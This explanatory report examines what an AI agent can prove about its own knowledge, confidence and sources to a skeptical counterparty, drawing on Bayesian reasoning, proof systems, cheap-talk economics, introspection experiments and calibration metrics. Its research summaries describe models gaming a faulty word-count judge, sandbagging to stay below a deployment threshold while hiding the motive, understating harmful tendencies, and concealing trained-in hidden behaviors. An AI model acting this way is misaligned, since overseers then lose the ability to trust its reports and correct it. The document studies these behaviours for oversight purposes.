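# What an AI system can certify about its own knowledge to a skeptical counterparty

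## Reports, evidence and certificates

A self-report is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes about its own knowledge, confidence, sources or internal states, such as how sure it is of an answer, where it learned it, or that it does not know. The counterparty is the person, organization or other AI system that receives the self-report, and it often has to act before it can find out whether the self-report is true. A counterparty with reason to doubt a statement can ask for a certificate, which is attached evidence that it can check without trusting the speaker. Only some self-reports can be certified in this way.

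Suppose an AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, writes to a software company: "I found a serious flaw in your program by reading this file. I am 90% sure of it, and I have told nobody else." The company did not build the agent, and the agent's operator earns a fee for every flaw the company accepts.

The message contains five claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The first is that the program has a serious flaw, which the company could check by examining the program, regardless of who reported it. The second is that the agent is 90% confident, and a single flaw that turns out to be real cannot show whether 90% was the right number. The third is about how the agent learned of the flaw. This claim can be false even if the others are true, since the agent may have read about the flaw on a forum and opened the file afterwards. The fourth,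 implied by "I have found", is that the agent holds the details and is not merely guessing that a program of this size must have a flaw somewhere. Handing over the details would prove this, but would also give away what the agent has to sell. Cryptographers have protocols, called proofs of knowledge, for some cases of this kind. The fifth is that the agent has told nobody else, and if that is true, there is no trace for the company to inspect.

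### How a language model produces a self-report

Most such agents run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights, when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples, and they then stay fixed until the developer updates the model. The activations are the numbers the units compute while the model processes a particular text. They change with every text, and the software normally discards them afterwards.

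The model uses its activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of each token's probability given the question and the tokens before it. This loop produces the "90" in "I am 90% sure" the same way it produces the name of the file. The software does not copy the figure from a separate measure of certainty. Developers then refine the model by rewarding outputs that people prefer, so how it describes its confidence or its sources depends partly on those preferences.

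*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) summarizes research on how the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. Researchers followed the model's activations and found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately, without that guidance. The tracing method recovers only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the researchers' picture is incomplete too. Still, the schoolbook answer is what one would expect from a system that produces a likely explanation regardless of what happened inside it.

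Self-reports can still be true. A model's sentences about chemistry are also generated text, and many are right because training has tied them to the facts of chemistry. A self-report would need a similar tie to the state it describes, with the state itself causing the report. Researchers call this property grounding. Whether models have it must be tested by experiment, and fluent wording is not evidence either way.

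### Honest, accurate and verifiable

A report is honest if it matches what the system represents as true, and accurate if it matches the facts. It is verifiable if the counterparty can tell whether it is true without relying on the system's word.

A report can be honest, accurate or verifiable without having the other two properties. If an agent misreads a function, represents it as flawed and says so without giving details, its report is honest but neither accurate nor verifiable. If an agent represents the program as sound but reports a flaw to collect the fee, and the program happens to have a flaw the agent never noticed, the report is only accurate. If an agent invents a crash and attaches a made-up input that supposedly triggers it, the report is dishonest and wrong, but it is verifiable because the company can run the input and see within a minute that nothing happens.

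Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that measures honesty separately from accuracy. They pressured a model to state something false, for instance by having it write publicity material for a client. They also asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and counted a consistent answer as the model's belief. A pressured statement that contradicted the belief counted as a lie, and a belief that contradicted the facts counted as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are of historical interest, but the result is still a reason not to treat a high score on factual questions as a sign of candor. Because the method infers belief from other answers, a system that told the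 same lie under neutral questioning would be classed as honest but mistaken.

### What "knows" can mean

The word "know" has several senses, and a self-report can be true in one and false in another. In the weakest sense, a system knows something if it stores the information. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of knowledge by how often a score ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. It compares scores based on the model's output probabilities with a score that a small classifier computes from the model's activations. On about 1,700 factual questions and three fairly small models, the activations held on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the outputs. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A model that says "I don't know"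 to such a question might be correctly reporting that it can't produce the answer, even though it stores it.

In a second, dispositional sense, a system knows something if it reliably answers correctly and uses the information where it is relevant. *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) defines a close concept, instrumental knowledge, by a set of abilities. Many philosophers also require a true belief with a justification. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about a hundred people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, on five philosophical definitions. Asked whether language models know things in practice, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly. A company with a possible flaw in its program does not need to settle this dispute. It can test the disposition by asking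 questions, but it needs access to the model's internals to look for stored information. A justification is useful to the company mainly when it can check the justification itself.

### How much a report should change the counterparty's mind

For all five claims the central test is the same: how much likelier is this report if the claim is true than if it is false? Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the answer into a number. In terms of odds it reads:

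odds after the report = odds before × P(report if true) ÷ P(report if false)

Suppose the company starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the flaw is real. If agents like this one send such a message 95% of the time when there is a flaw and 90% of the time when there isn't, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, and the message raises the company's belief to about 51%. Now suppose the agent attaches something the company can test, and that all true claims and 10% of false ones pass. The ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.10, or 10, and a pass raises the company's belief to about 91%.

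Half is a generous estimate of how many unsolicited flaw reports are real. The table therefore also includes a company that expects one in twenty to be real, as well as two stricter checks.

| Evidence | Occurs if true | Occurs if false | Belief, from 50% | Belief, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 95% | 90% | 51% | 5.3% |
| Loose check, passed | 100% | 10% | 91% | 34% |
| Strict check, passed | 100% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 98% |
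| Strict check that misses most true claims, passed | 30% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 94% |

In the last row, seven in ten true claims fail the check, but passing it is still very good evidence that a claim is true because almost no false claims pass. Failing is much weaker evidence that a claim is false. Starting from even odds, a failure lowers the probability that the claim is true only to about 41%.

### Completeness and soundness

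Computer scientists call the properties in the two middle columns completeness and soundness. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power. The verifier is the party or procedure that does the checking. A proof system is complete if a prover can get true statements to pass the check. It is sound if false statements almost never pass, whatever the prover does. A useful verifier needs both properties, since one that accepts everything is perfectly complete and one that rejects everything is perfectly sound.

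Soundness differs from an ordinary error rate because it must hold "however the prover behaves". Suppose the company in the example measured its 10% false-acceptance rate on reports from agents that had made innocent mistakes. If a dishonest agent can try the check in private, it can test false claims until one passes, which takes about ten attempts on average, and then submit only that one. Against this agent, the ratio falls toward 1 and the company learns almost nothing from a pass.

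For a bare statement, both probabilities in Bayes' rule depend on the speaker, and the company has to guess them from the speaker's record and incentives. A sound check limits the probability that a false claim passes, and that limit holds for every speaker, so a certificate can work between strangers.

An input that crashes the program comes close to this standard. The company runs it on a clean copy of its own software, and the wording of the message does not affect the outcome. Completeness is weaker, since some real flaws appear only under rare timing and will not show up when the company runs the input. The certificate also covers only part of the message. It establishes that the program crashes, but not that the crash is serious, that 90% was a sensible figure, or that the agent read the file and has kept quiet.

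### Cheap talk

A bare statement can still be informative if the speaker has little reason to mislead. Economists call a message cheap talk when it binds nobody, cannot be checked, and does not itself make the sender better or worse off. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver does not, and a receiver who hears the message and then takes an action that affects both. It shows that the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that in the best case for both sides, the messages become more informative as the two parties' preferences come closer.

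A standard version of the model fits the flaw report. Let severity be a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The company wants its effort to match the severity. The agent wants the effort to exceed the severity by a fixed bias *b*, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the effort and its own target. Exact reporting is unstable, because if the company took every number at face value, the agent would add *b* to it. Reporting ranges can be stable, provided that an agent whose flaw lies exactly on a boundary does equally well by naming the range below or the one above. The company responds to a range with effort equal to its midpoint. These conditions make each range 4*b* wider than the one below it.

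With a bias of 0.01, the scale can have up to seven ranges. With a bias of 0.05, it can have at most three: below 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and above 0.47. At 0.25 or more, there is only one range and the message carries no information. The widest range is always at the top, so the word "serious" is vaguest in the cases where the agent would most like the company to act.

In the extreme case, a sender wants the same response whatever the facts. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, notes that no message from such a sender is informative in equilibrium. This applies to an agent that always wants payment when the only question is whether the company pays. The 95% and 90% in the earlier calculation describe an agent near that extreme. Wolitzky also gives an exception, in which a seller has two goods and only wants to sell one, no matter which. The seller can credibly say which is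 better, because it gains nothing by naming the wrong one. In his example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, an agent that is paid once, for either of two flaws, could be believed about which is worse.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk is never credible and the view that it generally leads to efficient results. The theory needs some care when applied to AI systems, because it assumes a sender that skillfully pursues a known goal. A language model's tendencies come from its training and its instructions, and the company may know neither, in which case it must also estimate the bias *b*.

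Economists contrast cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. (What a listener can infer from silence in that case matters for claims of ignorance.) Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two as ends of a continuum. A deposit that the agent's operator loses if the flaw proves imaginary would put the report somewhere in between, because a false report would cost more than a true one.

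### What the counterparty can examine

How far a counterparty can get beyond taking the model's word depends on what it can examine. Often it has only the message, perhaps with the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer. That reasoning is also generated text. If the counterparty can also question the model, it has black-box access, meaning that it sees only inputs and outputs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current evaluations by outside parties use this level of access.

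The company may expose a bluff by asking the agent about the flaw in different words, or by asking which other functions call the faulty one. But ten consistent answers are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because the same weights will tend to repeat the same misreading. A question repeated later may also reach a different system, since providers update models without announcing it, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*.

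A counterparty with access to a model's weights and activations can look for signs of what the model represents, apart from what it says. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) include the ability to train the model further in this "white-box access". Developers grant it reluctantly, because leaks could expose their designs or the weights themselves. Time is also scarce. Charnock and colleagues mention that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Checking a report the model made last month is harder still, because operators rarely store activations. If nobody saved them at the time, someone must run the same model again on exactly the same input.

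An agent's software can log the files it opened, the tools it used and the messages it sent, and these records may survive when the activations do not. Such a log is direct evidence for or against the claim "I found it by reading this file", provided that someone other than the agent keeps it and the agent cannot edit it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" to mean access to logs without the model's internals, while Charnock and colleagues use it to mean a partial view of the internals, so a company promised "grey-box access" should ask which it will get. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can reconstruct events from its logs, and the model's provider can test whether corrupted training data was to blame, but an outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and can draw conclusions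 only with much lower confidence. The software company is usually in the regulator's position, because the agent and its logs belong to someone else.

The remaining kind of evidence is later outcomes. The company's engineers may confirm the flaw next week, and after a few hundred reports the company can test the agent's calibration by comparing its stated confidence with how often it was right. Outcomes arrive too late for the current decision, and they help least with the claim that the agent has told no one else. If an attacker uses the flaw tomorrow, the company will suspect that the agent told someone, but the attacker may have found it independently. Even if nobody ever uses the flaw, the agent may have told people who did nothing with it.

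## Whether a model's reports about itself come from its internal states

When the agent in the example writes "I am 90% sure", the software company wants that figure to change when the internal state it is meant to report changes. Researchers have defined several increasingly strict conditions for this, and a self-report can meet one but fail the next.

### Accuracy, grounding and privileged access

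A grounded self-report would change if the internal state it describes changed. A self-report can be accurate without being grounded. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training, without drawing on its own architecture to produce it.

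Even a report caused by the internal state it describes may tell listeners nothing they couldn't have found out themselves. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Song, Lederman and colleagues imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he then says that he has a fever, the fever has caused his report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer just as well. Similarly, when a language model rereads its own answer and infers something about itself, anyone else who reads the answer could make the same inference. Song and colleagues therefore define introspection as a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. A system that meets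 this definition has privileged access. The definition allows that an outsider could learn the same thing by using more computation, for instance in a long analysis of the model's activations.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add a stricter condition, second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a representation of the model's own representations. For example, the model might represent that it reached an answer by guessing. They contrast this with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow beyond a certain size. The rule's reports could be accurate, grounded and based on information that a reader of the text lacks, but the rule would still fail the condition because it doesn't represent the model's state as a state.

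A counterparty can often rely on a model's report that doesn't involve second-order computation, just as a homeowner can rely on a smoke alarm that has no concept of fire. But a simple alarm also goes off for burnt toast, so second-order computation matters more when someone relies on a report outside the conditions in which it was tested.

### The temperature experiment

Comşa and Shanahan described a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly inferred its own temperature, a setting in the software that picks each token. At a low temperature, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at a high temperature, it picks less likely tokens more often. Song and colleagues later tested this case, in which the model had seemed to introspect.

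Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to say whether their sampling temperature was high or low. At all 21 temperatures tested, from 0 to 2, the models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. In a further study, other models were given the prompt and the finished sentence and guessed the temperature of the model that had written it. The models that wrote the sentences guessed no better than these other models, and neither group did better than chance.

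The models were evidently judging the style of the text. This result is weaker evidence about self-reports in general, because temperature is unusually hard to introspect on. The software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so the setting affects the activations only through the words it led to. A model's uncertainty about an answer is a fairer test, since it leaves traces in the activations.

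### Predicting one's own behavior

A model's future behavior is also a fairer target for its self-reports, since the same weights produce both the behavior and the prediction. In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow task) to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behavior. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), the first model still predicted its own behavior better than the second model did, so it apparently drew on something the records did not contain. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access, but point out that the model may simply have worked out its answer internally and reported it.

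Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for the same advantage without fine-tuning. Their test suite, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. A model has to:

- say which word will come, for example, fifth in its answer;
- predict which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length;
- tell which of five similar questions led to one of its answers;
- write clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of itself.

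Ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time). Their absolute scores were often modest, ranging from 38% to 60% on the word-prediction task.

The target model can win this comparison more easily than the one Binder and colleagues set up, because the rival models had not been trained on the target's behavior. The target may have more information about its own habits of phrasing than these rivals do, without having any access to itself that a model trained on its behavior would lack.

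Models do much worse when asked about their tendencies in the abstract. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct statements about how they would behave in a described situation had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, and the models understated their harmful behavior. Their answers about how AI assistants in general would behave predicted their own behavior better, with a correlation of 0.16. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an experiment in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their judgments tracked the probabilities they themselves assigned to the sentences no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

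In another group of experiments, models predict labels derived from their own activations. The experimenter sorts a model's internal responses to a set of texts into groups, shows the model some labeled examples and asks it to label new ones. Success doesn't establish that the model has access to its activations, because the input text alone may be enough to predict the labels. Singh and colleagues repeated two such tasks with simple classifiers that saw only the input words, as represented before the network processes them, and these classifiers matched or outperformed the models. One task concerned how strongly a fact stored in the model competes with a false claim in the prompt. Llama 3 70B chose the right one of three labels 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only two names from the text, such as "France" and "Rome", did so 50% of the time. In a task built on ethical judgments,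 Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the texts, and the models' accuracy fell to about what they would get by always guessing the more common label.

### Concept injection

The direct test of grounding is to change an internal state and see whether the report follows, which none of these experiments does. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, ran such a test with a method called concept injection. To get a pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then gave the model a different prompt, in which he explained that researchers can inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model processed this prompt, he added the pattern to its activations. A trial counted as a success only if the answer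 was coherent and included both a claim of detection and the right concept. The claim also had to come before the model wrote the word, so that the model could not have based it on its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best strength and about two thirds of the way through the network's layers, its successive stages of processing. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's production models claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected the patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and the injections did not make the model answer yes.

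By Bayes' rule, a yes from this model is good evidence of an injection. With no false alarms in 100 trials, a false-alarm rate above 3% is unlikely, so a yes is probably at least six times as likely after an injection as without one. Any other answer is poor evidence against an injection, since it lowers the probability only from 50% to about 44%.

Two findings limit what one can infer about ordinary use. When Lindsey asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection. And even when models detect an injection correctly, they add details that no one can verify and that may be invented, such as that the thought felt artificial or vivid.

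In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the conversation as if the model had answered with it. The model then said the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before that answer, the model tended to say it had intended the word. The claim "I meant to say that" therefore depended partly on earlier activations, and an outsider could make it false by altering them.

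### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models. They scored detecting an injection separately from identifying the injected concept, and the results differed. Of Qwen3-235B's wrong guesses about the concept, 74.8% were "apple". Putting the right word into the conversation beforehand helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them detect an injection. When the injection stopped before the model began its answer, Qwen's rate of naming the concept dropped sharply. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models have an internal signal that something is unusual and then guess at its content. Some guesses are right because the injected pattern makes the model more likely to talk about the concept.

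Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that a model can answer yes for reasons other than detecting an injection. At one setting, Qwen under injection answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, the models reported injections into another model as often as into themselves. At some layers, though, first-person detections clearly exceeded all of these control responses, so Lederman and Mahowald still count the remaining effect as introspection.

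Macar, Yang and colleagues traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They looked for features, which are recurring patterns of activation that researchers can single out. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise push the model toward answering no. Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on a common set of later ones. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms, which fits the finding that models notice a disturbance more often than they identify it.

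Models learn to answer no by default when asked about an injection, and they learn this after their initial training on text. The base version of Gemma, which has had only that initial training, claimed an injection in 42% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, a model whose developer publishes every training stage, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after the model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detections became about six times as frequent, but some false alarms also occurred.

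| Model | Claims an injection when there is one | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not scored separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer for each | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer for each | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The two Gemma rows come from nearly the same network, so training can stop a model from reporting an internal signal without removing the signal. A counterparty who sees only the answers cannot tell a model that lacks the signal from one that has learned to deny having it.

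### Doubts about the positive results

In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nobody altered its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, frequently called these trials injections too. When they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". The models were responding to something real but reporting the wrong cause. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because no one outside Anthropic has access to their activations, so a skeptic has to take Anthropic's word for the best-known positive result.

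In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found that none of the eight open-weight models tested, each with at most 15 billion weights, detected changes to its own activations. Ferrara gave each model an ordinary test question, altered the model's activations at one layer, and asked whether its computation had changed. In sham trials, the model got the same test question with nothing altered.

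Ferrara scored the answers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen trial with an alteration gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. A model that always says yes also gets 0.5.

For two models of about 7 billion weights, Ferrara collected 11,216 pairs of trials and obtained an AUROC of about 0.5007. The data rule out an advantage over guessing of more than 0.15 percentage points. The comparison across all eight models was also at chance, but it used only 508 pairs, so it is much less precise.

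The models' activations did contain information about the alterations. Ferrara trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, to tell altered trials from sham ones. It was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen2.5 7B and 75% of the time for Mistral 7B. After fine-tuning to report such alterations, Qwen correctly classified all 200 test trials, which used alterations not included in its training. Without fine-tuning, Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but it stated lower confidence after an alteration. Its stated confidence alone weakly distinguished altered trials from sham ones, with an AUROC of 0.647. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar gap for injected "pain" states. These states changed a model's behavior, and the model could learn to name them without error, but it almost never reported them without such training.

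Ferrara's null result and Lindsey's positive one are compatible because the experiments used different models and different kinds of alteration. Ferrara's alterations did not represent any concept, and Lindsey had found that Opus 4.1 noticed random patterns in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a higher strength. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered how OLMo 3 32B processed one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they made the alteration at the first layer and 37.7% of the time when they made it six layers later, compared with 11% for guessing. Performance therefore also depends on the layer, and failure at one layer does not prove a general inability.

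Success at this task is less impressive because the disturbance is easy to detect. In the same study, a probe could locate the altered sentence 37% of the time in an untrained network with random weights. A model can learn to report the disturbance without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

Experiments on small open models show that a network can contain information about itself without reporting it, and that training can enable it to do so. They do not show how often frontier models fail to report such information. Some evidence suggests that size helps. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models of several sizes to choose according to hidden preferences. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, began to describe those preferences accurately. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most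 capable models in Lindsey's tests and also the best at detection, but among the other Claude models, detection did not improve consistently with capability. Since these models date from 2025 or earlier, their rates are a poor guide to the models companies face now.

The positive results still support the limited claim that some large models sometimes report an internal state because they are in that state. A reader of the text could not have produced these reports. The states are mostly artificial disturbances, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether statements such as "I am 90% sure" or "I found it by reading this file" have a comparable cause.

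### Training models to report on themselves

If the link between a model's internal states and its reports is weak by default but trainable, developers can try to strengthen it for the states that matter. OpenAI has trained models to write a "confession" after answering a request, in which the model lists the requirements a good answer should have met and states whether its own answer met them. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can admit it without losing the reward it gained.

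In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up to OpenAI's 2025 paper, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect training models to confess to work even with a judge that the model could fool. If an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 10% of the time and a cheat passes 50% of the time, training will favor the cheat. A false denial in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but it is easy for the model to show how it cheated and for the judge to confirm it. If an honest confession succeeds more than half the time, training will favor honesty.

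In one experiment, researchers asked a model for sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and graded its answers with a judge that counted words badly. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at spotting bad answers as training went on. But the model's confessions, which the same judge graded, became more accurate and ended near 100% accuracy.

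In the follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, on tests that the training had not covered. After the training, the model more often admitted that its misbehavior had made it fail a requirement. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model learns that scoring above 50% will block its deployment. It often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not mention its motive of staying below the limit, which an outsider would find hardest to establish from the answers alone.

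Confessions also fail more often when the model was confused than when it cheated. An agent that misread the file in the example would have nothing to confess. It is also unclear whether confessions use privileged access. The confessing model can draw on the activations behind its original answer, but Barak and colleagues had not yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own work than about another model's. Without that test, we can't rule out that a confession could be a competent review of the transcript that any other model could have written.

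Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe tendencies acquired in fine-tuning. They gave hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B one known behavior each, such as playing down fire risks, and then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that made every copy describe its own behavior. They tested the adapter on the 56 models of AuditBench, a benchmark whose makers gave each model a hidden behavior and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model's behavior. At least one was right 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% of the time with the next-best tool.

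The adapter also produces false reports. It described sandbagging in 33% of responses from two models that did sandbag and in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that did not. If sandbagging was initially as likely as not, one such response raises its probability to only about 68%. Models can also make false confessions without an adapter. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it, among them inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A model that training has made ready to admit things lacks the reluctance to incriminate itself that makes a person's admission credible.

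### Whether an outsider can check what a self-report adds

A simple argument seems to show that self-reports can never give a skeptic the new, checkable information he needs. A self-report tells him something new only if he has no access to the state it describes, and he can't check the report without that access.

The argument depends on using "access" in one sense throughout. Song and colleagues say a model has privileged access if an outsider can't get the same information with as little computation. An outsider may still be able to get it with more computation, and can then check a sample of the model's reports. Suppose a developer can check whether any particular self-report was right, but doing so takes a lot of computation. The developer picks 300 reports at random after the model has made them and finds no errors. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of all the reports in that batch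 are wrong. This holds however the model behaves, as long as it cannot predict which reports the developer will pick. The self-reports are still useful because they take much less computation than the checks, and the sample gives the developer evidence that the unchecked reports are reliable too.

Sampling does not help with states that no one can verify. An outsider can still test the process that produces the reports, either by creating a known state, as in the injection experiments, or by waiting for outcomes that show whether earlier reports were right. People test thermometers the same way, in water of known temperature, and then rely on them elsewhere. The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong, because an outsider can have evidence for a report that he cannot check individually.

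That evidence is only as strong as the reasons for thinking that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. For thermometers, physics explains why the liquid expands the same way in both. Researchers have only begun to develop such an explanation for language models. For example, Macar and colleagues studied the circuit behind detection, and Atkinson and colleagues tested whether a decision and the report about it share internal causes.

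Some results suggest that reliable self-reporting extends to cases outside training. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter worked on behaviors and training methods not encountered in its own training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that had learned to admit simple factual mistakes also began to admit hidden objectives.

However, the adapter described two hidden behaviors in 22% and 26% of answers when the model acquired them after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when the model had them from the start. The second case is closer to the situation of a counterparty asking about a model's ordinary tendencies. An accurate report may also depend on something that accompanies the state in the tests rather than on the state itself. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues that found such reports, and found fewer after training with direct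 interventions.

How reliably a model admits its failures may vary between runs of the same training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times by one procedure, which rewarded only correct solutions to arithmetic puzzles. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In the same study, a phrase that training tied to an explicit cue appeared almost perfectly reliably in every run, so rewarding honest reports directly may give more consistent results.

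The hardest case is a model with a reason to mislead. Tests with known interventions mostly measure how a model reports when nothing depends on the answer, while soundness requires that false reports be rejected however the model behaves. A model that can distinguish a test from real use may report truthfully only in the test. Shenoy and colleagues came closer to this case by testing models trained to conceal their behavior, though those models had learned to resist questions but not the adapter.

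The software company in the example cannot run any of these tests because it does not have the agent's weights or activations. It could ask the developer or an auditor for the error rate of the agent's self-reports, measured on the version that sent the message and on claims of the same kind. An error rate for an earlier version would be much weaker evidence, even if both versions find flaws equally well.

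## Stated confidence and how to test it

The software company can compare the agent's earlier confidence figures with what turned out to be true, even though it cannot see what caused the agent to write "I am 90% sure". It needs only a list of past statements and a reliable way to find out which were right. Where activations are available, a probe can also read a measure of confidence from them.

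### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated if 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true, and the same holds for every other figure it states. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, for example 80% to 90%, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

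ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

An ECE of 0 is perfect. Because ECE doesn't show whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident, researchers often also report the overconfidence gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy over all answers. ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins, and small samples inflate it. A perfectly calibrated agent with ten answers in each of ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance.

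Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, which here is the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, while ECE reflects only calibration.

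Suppose that three agents each send the company 100 flaw reports, of which 60 are real:

| What the agent states | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every report | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% for 50 reports (45 real), 30% for the other 50 (15 real) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
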